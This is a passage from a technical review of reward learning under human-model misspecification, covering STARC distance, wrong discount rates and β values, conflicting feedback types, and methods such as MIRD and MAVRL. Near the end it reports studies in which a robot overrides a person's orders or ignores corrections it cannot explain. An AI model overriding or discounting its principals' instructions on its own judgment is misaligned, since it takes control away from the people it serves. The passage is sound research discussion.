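| Which behaviour is best | Any error, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often in every state |
| The ranking of all possible behaviour | Only a wrong β |

The condition in the first row is easy to meet. Someone who takes the best action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random is not Boltzmann-rational, but the learner can still infer what they consider best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues find a similar limit for people who are still learning a task. If the only assumption is that the person's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero, the learner can in general infer their preferred action in each state but not how they rank the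 others. If the careful route is truly better, the robot arm demonstrations fail even the first row's condition, because the person takes that route only 20% of the time.

These definitions treat two rewards as either equivalent or not, so a slight error counts the same as a complete reversal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a measure called the STARC distance. To compute it, one takes these steps:

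1. Remove from each reward everything that can't affect the ranking of behaviour, such as potential shaping.
2. Rescale what remains to length 1.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all behaviour identically and 1 if they rank it in opposite orders. A reward that scores all behaviour equally is 0.5 away from any reward that doesn't. The worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst behaviour, is small if and only if the distance is small.

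Skalse and Abate use this measure to state exactly which errors are tolerable. The Boltzmann-rational model keeps the distance below a chosen limit if, and only if, the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is within that limit of theirs. The distance therefore depends on which reward would lead a Boltzmann-rational person to behave the same way, not on how irrational the behaviour looks. A person who prefers the careful route but takes it 20% of the time acts exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person who prefers the quick one, so the distance is 1.

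### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate then prove three negative results. The first is that, for any human model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, some opposite rewards lead to almost the same behaviour, so even a tiny bias can make the learner confuse them. With two routes and β = 1, a person takes the careful route 50.5% of the time if they prefer it by 0.02 points, and 49.5% of the time if they prefer the quick route by 0.02 points. A bias of one percentage point is therefore enough to make the learner infer the opposite preference.

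This is a weak reason for pessimism, because someone so close to indifference hardly minds which route the robot takes. Skalse and Abate (2024) acknowledge in a longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the proof relies on rewards near zero, which may be unlikely in practice. Setting a minimum size for the reward helps only if it applies to the part that affects choices, because potential shaping can make up nearly all of a reward without affecting any choice. If the engineer knows that the person prefers one route by at least one point, a bias has to shift the person's choices by more than 23 percentage points to reverse the inferred preference.

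The second result is harder to dismiss. If the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, no guarantee below a STARC distance of 0.5 is possible. Suppose the careful route has two steps, first to a corner of the desk and then to the goal. The person loses 1 point on the first step and nothing on the second, while the quick route is worth 0, so they prefer the quick route. Their discount rate is 0.91, but the engineer assumes 0.90. The learner can find only the discounted total for the careful route, so these two rewards fit their choices equally well:

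| Reward for the careful route | Total at 0.90 (assumed) | Total at 0.91 (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| −1, then 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −181, then +200 | −1 | +1 |

The second reward differs from the first only by potential shaping for a discount rate of 0.90, so the added terms cancel exactly at that rate. At 0.91 they do not cancel, and the robot prefers the careful route. This can happen however small the mismatch between the discount rates is, because a larger bonus and penalty can make up for a smaller difference.

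If the robot also plans with 0.90 on the same desk, it takes the quick route whichever reward the learner chose. In general, a robot that reuses the learner's wrong assumptions in the same environment does what the person usually did there. But someone who wanted only that could copy the behaviour directly, and the main reason to infer a reward is to use it somewhere else.

The third result is the corresponding one for a wrong model of the dynamics. Suppose a person moves through a slippery grid, where trying to go right is equally likely to move them straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward gives +1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for going straight and +2 for either diagonal. Both average +1, so we can't tell them apart from the person's attempts to go right. If the same action always moved the person straight right, it would earn +1 under the first reward and −1 under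 the second.

When the error is in the discount rate or the dynamics, every true reward has these misleading alternatives. But the learner can choose a misleading reward only if it is among the candidates. If no step can gain or lose more than 10 points, shaping can shift the total in the discounting example by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a one-point preference. The slippery-grid example no longer works if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, not on where the action leads. In their longer treatment, Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions can remove some of the negative results. But their 2023 paper shows that restricting the reward to states and actions still allows a form of shaping based on the expected next state, so a wrong model of the dynamics may still do some harm.

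Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features rules out most strange combinations of bonuses and penalties, but it may also rule out the true reward, as it did when the reward model omitted closeness to the person's body. A neural network is less likely to exclude the true reward but more likely to include misleading rewards.

### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Hong and colleagues are optimistic about better human models, while Skalse and Abate warn that even slight misspecification can lead to very large errors. The theorems don't contradict each other. Much of the difference comes from how they measure error, as three cases with two routes show:

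| True advantage of the careful route | Inferred advantage | Squared parameter distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 1 |
| +2.20 | +0.41 | 3.2 | 0 |
| +2.20 | −1.39 | 12.8 | 1 |

The parameters barely change in the top row, but the robot takes the wrong route. In the middle row, they change a lot and the robot still takes the right one. Skalse and Abate criticise parameter distance for this reason. STARC also has a weakness. It discards the size of the reward, so it gives reversing a trivial preference the same weight as reversing a strong one.

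The two groups also make different assumptions about what the data can determine. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits best, which rules out the ambiguity that produced the −181 and +200. This explains how they can prove that a small error in the discount rate changes behaviour only in proportion, while Skalse and Abate prove that it can leave the reward almost unconstrained. Although the behaviour changes little, many rewards explain it equally well, and they disagree once the discount rate changes. This couldn't happen in Hong and colleagues' experiments, which had a single unknown number.

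Finally, Hong and colleagues bound the average error over datasets, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward the learner might return. This worst-case standard is very demanding, and failing to meet it doesn't show that a typical learner will go wrong. Skalse and Abate also object, fairly, that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition and that nobody has shown when to expect it.

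Hong and colleagues' account is probably more accurate for a robot arm whose reward uses three or four well-chosen features and that works on desks like those in the training data. Skalse and Abate's warning deserves more weight when the engineer plans to use a neural-network reward in new environments.

### When a wrong β is harmless

According to Skalse and Abate, a wrong β never changes the ranking of behaviour, but overestimating β sharply raised regret in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations. The results differ because of how much the learner knows in each case.

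In Skalse and Abate's setting, the learner has the exact frequency of every action and can infer a reward of any size, so a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. If someone takes the careful route 90% of the time, the learner infers an advantage of 2.20 for that route at β = 1 and 0.22 at β = 10, ranking it higher in both cases. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the condition that the rescaled reward must be among the learner's candidate rewards. A learner that fixes the length of the weight vector in advance can't rescale it, so a wrong β may change the direction of the weights.

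With only a few responses, the learner doesn't know how often the person gives each response, so if it assumes too high a β, one mistake can outweigh several correct answers. More data removes this harm if the learner can rescale the reward.

More data don't help when demonstrations and comparisons have to share a scale. Suppose each second of delay costs the person 2 points, and each extra 10 cm between the cup and the laptop gains them 1. The demonstrations take place on desks without a laptop, so they reveal only the weight on delay. The comparisons show routes of equal duration, so they reveal only the weight on distance. The person's β is 0.5 in demonstrations and 2 in comparisons, but the learner assumes 1 for both:

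| | True weight | Real β | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second of delay | −2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 cm further from the laptop | +1 | 2 | +2 |

Now the robot can take a route that lasts one second longer and keeps the cup 10 cm further away. The route is worth −1 to the person, but the robot computes +1 and takes it. The trade-off depends only on the ratio between the two assumed β values, which here is wrong by a factor of four. If both values were wrong by the same factor, both weights would change by that factor and the trade-off would not change. No response depends on both weights, so the joint fit is still perfect and the likelihood-ratio test finds no conflict, however much data the engineer collects.

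The same problem can occur within the demonstrations alone. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers a β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere, not one that varies from state to state. If the arm is harder to control near the edge of the desk, the person's preferences there will look weaker than they are.

### What the size of a conflict implies

The likelihood-ratio statistic is a poor measure of the error in the reward. Collecting ten times as many responses in the same proportions multiplies it by ten without changing either fitted reward. It can also be large when the robot would behave correctly, as it was for the person whose demonstrations and comparisons both favoured the careful route but differed in reliability. In the example with delay and distance, the statistic was zero but the robot chose wrongly.

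The distance between the two separately fitted rewards is more informative. If both feedback types reflect the same true reward, at least one of the fitted rewards must be wrong by at least half that distance. For the robot arm, the distance is 3.58 in log-odds, so the estimate from demonstrations, the estimate from comparisons, or both must be off by at least 1.79. The error could be larger, because the two estimates may also share a bias of any size.

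An upper limit on the error requires outside information about the biases. Suppose the engineer is confident that neither type of feedback shifts the log-odds by more than B. The demonstrations then place the true advantage of the careful route within B of −1.39, and the comparisons place it within B of +2.20. It must lie where the two ranges overlap:

| Largest plausible bias, B | True advantage of the careful route |
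|---|---|
| 1.5 | Impossible, since the ranges don't overlap |
| 2 | Between +0.20 and +0.61 |
| 3 | Between −0.80 and +1.61 |

If both feedback types had instead given +2.20, a B of 2 would allow any value from +0.20 to +4.20. So once the engineer has a trustworthy limit on the biases, a large conflict narrows the range of possible rewards more than agreement does. For the robot arm, that limit has to be below 2.20 to establish that the person prefers the careful route. The engineer can estimate the limit by measuring how far the person's choices depart from the human model's predictions on tasks with a known reward. The estimate is only useful if the person's biases are about the same in the real task.

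## What a learner can do before the cause is known

While the engineer looks for the cause of a conflict between feedback types, the robot still needs a belief about the reward and a rule for acting on it. The standard approach of multiplying the likelihoods of all the feedback works badly in this case.

### Why multiplying likelihoods misleads

Suppose the person takes the careful route in 20 of 100 demonstrations and prefers it in 90 of 100 comparisons. Separate fits estimate the rate of careful choices at 12 to 28% for demonstrations and 84 to 96% for comparisons (95% confidence intervals). A joint fit with one β estimates it at 48 to 62%. The joint fit therefore implies, with some confidence, that the person has little preference between the routes, although neither type of feedback suggests this. Its interval would be the same if the person had chosen the careful route 55 times out of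 100 in both types, so it doesn't show that the two types disagree.

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) explains why combining a prior with conflicting data can produce a compromise that neither supports. If both have the shape of a normal distribution, their tails shrink so fast that each gives almost no probability to the values most probable under the other. Values in between are improbable under both, but less extremely so, and the product of the prior and the likelihood is highest there. Gagnon's remedy is a prior with heavier tails, which loses most or all of its influence when it conflicts with the data. This works if the data are trustworthy, as Gagnon assumes, but an engineer with conflicting demonstrations and comparisons doesn't know which to discard.

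A related remedy treats both feedback types alike. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes how to add a vague component to a prior built from earlier studies, with a weight equal to the probability that those studies are irrelevant. An engineer could form a separate belief about the careful route's advantage from each feedback type, replace 10% of each belief with a flat one, and multiply the two. With the data above, about 47% of the resulting belief lies near the demonstrations' estimate, 47% lies near the comparisons' estimate, and 5% is spread over the whole range.

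### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The choice of a broader belief is harder when the reward has many features. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study a learner that has two conflicting reward functions from different sources. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. She may want to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. They propose four desiderata for the combined belief:

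- **It includes every mixture of the two sources' weights.** If each source has a few wrong weights, the true reward may take some weights from one source and some from the other.
- **It includes intermediate trade-offs.** Suppose one reward leads an assistant to book a nine-hour flight for $1 and the other a one-hour flight for $9. The belief should also include rewards that favour five hours for $2 or two hours for $6.
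- **It is informative about behaviour.** If both rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the belief should too. The strictest version applies this to each feature separately.
- **It is balanced.** The belief should lead to each source's behaviour about equally often, even if one reward function uses larger numbers.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), builds the belief from behaviour instead of averaging weights:

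1. Draw a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories, using a near-optimal agent with the first reward for a share b of them and one with the second reward for the rest.
3. Fit a single reward to the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated everything.
4. Repeat with new values of b, and use the fitted rewards as the belief.

Each fitted reward is a compromise, but together they cover the range from one source's behaviour to the other's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that an agent following any of these rewards has average feature totals between those of the two original agents. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, the agent therefore earns at least as much true reward as the worse original agent. But if the reward model omits the person's dislike of hot coffee near their body, a compromise route could pass closer to them than either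 original route and be worse than both.

MIRD satisfies the fourth desideratum and the strictest version of the third, but generally not the first two. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for every mixture of the two sources' weights. It satisfies the first, second and fourth, but only the weakest version of the third, which applies when all the mixtures lead to the same behaviour. The number of mixtures doubles with each feature on which the sources disagree, so ten such features give 1,024 mixtures.

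### Caution and usefulness in a simulated kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a small grid world where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. Every cooking step is irreversible. The agent weighs the value of each action against a penalty for reducing what it could still achieve under other rewards it considers possible. It can therefore start a plan and stop before a step that would rule out something the person may want.

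In one test, the first reward gave 3 points for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD the agent made dough, because every reward it considered possible favoured cake or toast. With MIRD-IF it kept the flour, because one possible reward combined the first source's zero for toast with the second's zero for cake, leaving only pasta worth making. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this case to illustrate two desirable properties that call for opposite behaviour. Making dough is useful if at least one source is right about what to cook, but a mistake if both overrate their favourite dish.

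Too much caution can also stop an agent from doing something both sources support. In another test, both rewards favoured cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1. A baseline that assumed normally distributed errors of a fixed size gave the weight a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which implies a 22% chance that the person dislikes cake. The agent baked a cake with every method except this one.

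In a third test, one reward gave toast 1 point and the other gave cake between 0.01 and 0.7 points. Ideally, the agent would make dough and then wait. When the two rewards were added, the agent always made toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to let the larger reward dominate, though the agent sometimes did nothing because a fitted reward had given dough a negative weight.

These tests used five random seeds and no human feedback. MIRD has to solve a reward-learning problem for every sample, and the experiments used a known environment with few enough states to list. The method is practical for an arm with two candidate rewards and a few features, but nobody has shown that it works with large neural networks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also didn't test whether the broader belief helps an agent choose better questions.

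### One reward from four types of feedback

MAVRL, the method by Baur and colleagues, infers a single reward directly from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate human model for each type. The ratings model divides the range of possible rewards into ordered categories. In the stops model, a supervisor becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes add up. One neural network estimates a mean and a variance for the reward at each point, another estimates action values, and training fits both networks to all the feedback together.

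Baur and colleagues tested how well the method copes when one type of feedback doesn't match its human model. In the table, 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is that of random behaviour:

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff grid | Sparse-reward grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Comparisons | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Ratings | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stops | 100 | 90 | 100 |
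| Demonstrations | 38 | 50 | 73 |
| All four | 43 | 50 | 54 |

On the cliff and sparse-reward grids, the two in the paper's main table, the learner kept at least 90% of its performance when comparisons, ratings or stops were wrong, but only 38 to 50% when demonstrations were wrong. Learners with only one type of feedback kept 10 to 79% on these grids when that type was wrong.

The learner had only one demonstration, but 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. It assumed a β of 10 for that demonstration when the true value was 0.1. Overestimating β also raised regret sharply in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, so engineers using this method should be especially careful about the β for demonstrations. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, and some are very uncertain. The 50 for demonstrations on the sparse-reward grid, for instance, has a standard error of 16.7.

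The experiment is weak evidence about the conflicts discussed here. All the feedback was simulated, and most of the corruption was random noise that the learner didn't expect. The exception was stops, where the simulated supervisor intervened less readily than the learner assumed. No test included a feedback type that consistently favoured a different reward, as can happen with a bias or a missing feature.

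### How good performance can hide a conflict

When three types of feedback compensate for a fourth, the robot may perform well and the engineer may never notice the disagreement. This is fine if the fourth type is noise. But if only the fourth type shows that the person cares about the laptop, the other three have outweighed the most important evidence.

Suppose the person takes the careful route in 2 of 10 demonstrations and prefers it in 171 of 190 comparisons. A joint fit with one β predicts 86.5% careful choices in both types:

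| Feedback | Log loss of the joint fit | Log loss of a separate fit |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 responses | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 190 comparisons | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 demonstrations | 1.63 | 0.50 |

The joint fit is much worse than guessing for the demonstrations, even though the overall figure of 0.40 looks acceptable next to the 0.69 of guessing. A learner can reveal this problem by reporting each feedback type's fit next to the fit that type achieves alone.

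*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* trains a separate reward model for each feedback type and combines them in an ensemble, which keeps disagreement between the types visible. In Baur and colleagues' tests, averaging separately trained models scored 55 on the cliff grid and 47 on the trap grid, far below joint learning. An engineer can let the robot act on the joint reward and keep the separate models to monitor for conflict.

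### Asking, ignoring or acting cautiously

A broader belief doesn't automatically make a robot more cautious. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when each decision is independent of the next and the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best action depends only on the average weights in the belief. If the robot arm thinks the careful route's advantage is equally likely to be −1.39 or +2.20, the average is +0.41, so it takes that route just as it would if it were certain of +0.41. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can do something else, such as ask, wait or keep both options open.

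Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings when situational confidence falls below its threshold. If a person and a robot are carrying something together, the robot can stop and ask. If the robot is doing a task alone and the person corrects it occasionally, the robot can ignore corrections it can't explain. A robot that plans under uncertainty can minimise the expected cost over its whole belief, though exact planning is too slow for large problems. The following table applies these ideas to conflicting feedback:

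| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | The person is available, and a mistake would be costly or irreversible | Too many interruptions, or an answer with the same bias |
| Ignore the unexplained input | The robot already has a reward that works, and the input is occasional | The input was right |
| Act on a broader belief | Some action is acceptable under both rewards or keeps both options open | Both rewards are wrong, or the robot does too little |

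The value of asking depends on how much reward a wrong choice would lose. If the two estimates are in reward points on the same scale and are equally likely to be right, the careful route loses 0.70 points on average compared with always choosing correctly, and the quick route loses 1.10. A reliable answer is therefore worth up to 0.70 points per run. If the robot will make 20 runs before the engineer finds the cause, asking once is worth up to about 14 points. Asking before every run would be worthwhile only if each interruption reduced the reward by less than 0.70 points.

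*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that act on computers and in the physical world, says that an agent may reasonably attempt a reversible action when slightly unsure, but that the same doubt may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) adds that an agent needs to compare the consequences of acting, gathering evidence, asking or handing over to a person. Records of past behaviour are little help with this because they show only the consequences of the option the agent chose.

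Asking also requires someone who can give a good answer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with access to a mentor can earn high reward even when some mistakes are permanent. But in a feedback conflict, the mentor may be the person who gave the conflicting feedback. Asking them to compare the same misleading recordings again would probably repeat the error, so the robot should ask a question that distinguishes between the likely explanations for the conflict. It can also name the feature it is unsure about, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.

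*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act. Declining always gives a reward of zero, while acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. This setup fits a robot arm that can put the cup down and wait, but not a car in moving traffic, where stopping may be the most dangerous choice.

Ignoring feedback makes the robot do worse if the feedback was right. If the engineer discards the demonstrations and the person does dislike hot coffee nearby, every careful run loses 1.39 points. If the engineer discards the comparisons and the demonstrations were only slips, every quick run loses 2.20. The robot also loses the evidence that could have revealed its mistake. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses a less drastic rule, which scales each change to the weights by the probability that the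 correction concerns a feature the robot knows.

Milli and colleagues show when a robot should trust the person over its own model. In their simulations, a person gives orders and the robot may override them if its inferred reward favours another action. Overriding earned more reward than obeying every order when the robot's model was correct or had irrelevant extra features, but could earn less when the model was missing features. They therefore had the robot obey the first ten orders and check how often it would have chosen to follow an order after learning from that order alone. A maximum-likelihood learner with the right features should nearly always choose to follow it. If the robot often would not have, it went on obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

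When the model can't explain a person's input, Bobu and colleagues' robot discounts the input, while Milli and colleagues' robot discounts the model. An engineer can combine the two approaches by separating what the robot does now from what it learns. When the person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the robot can move as directed and store the correction, but leave its weights unchanged until the engineer knows what the push meant.
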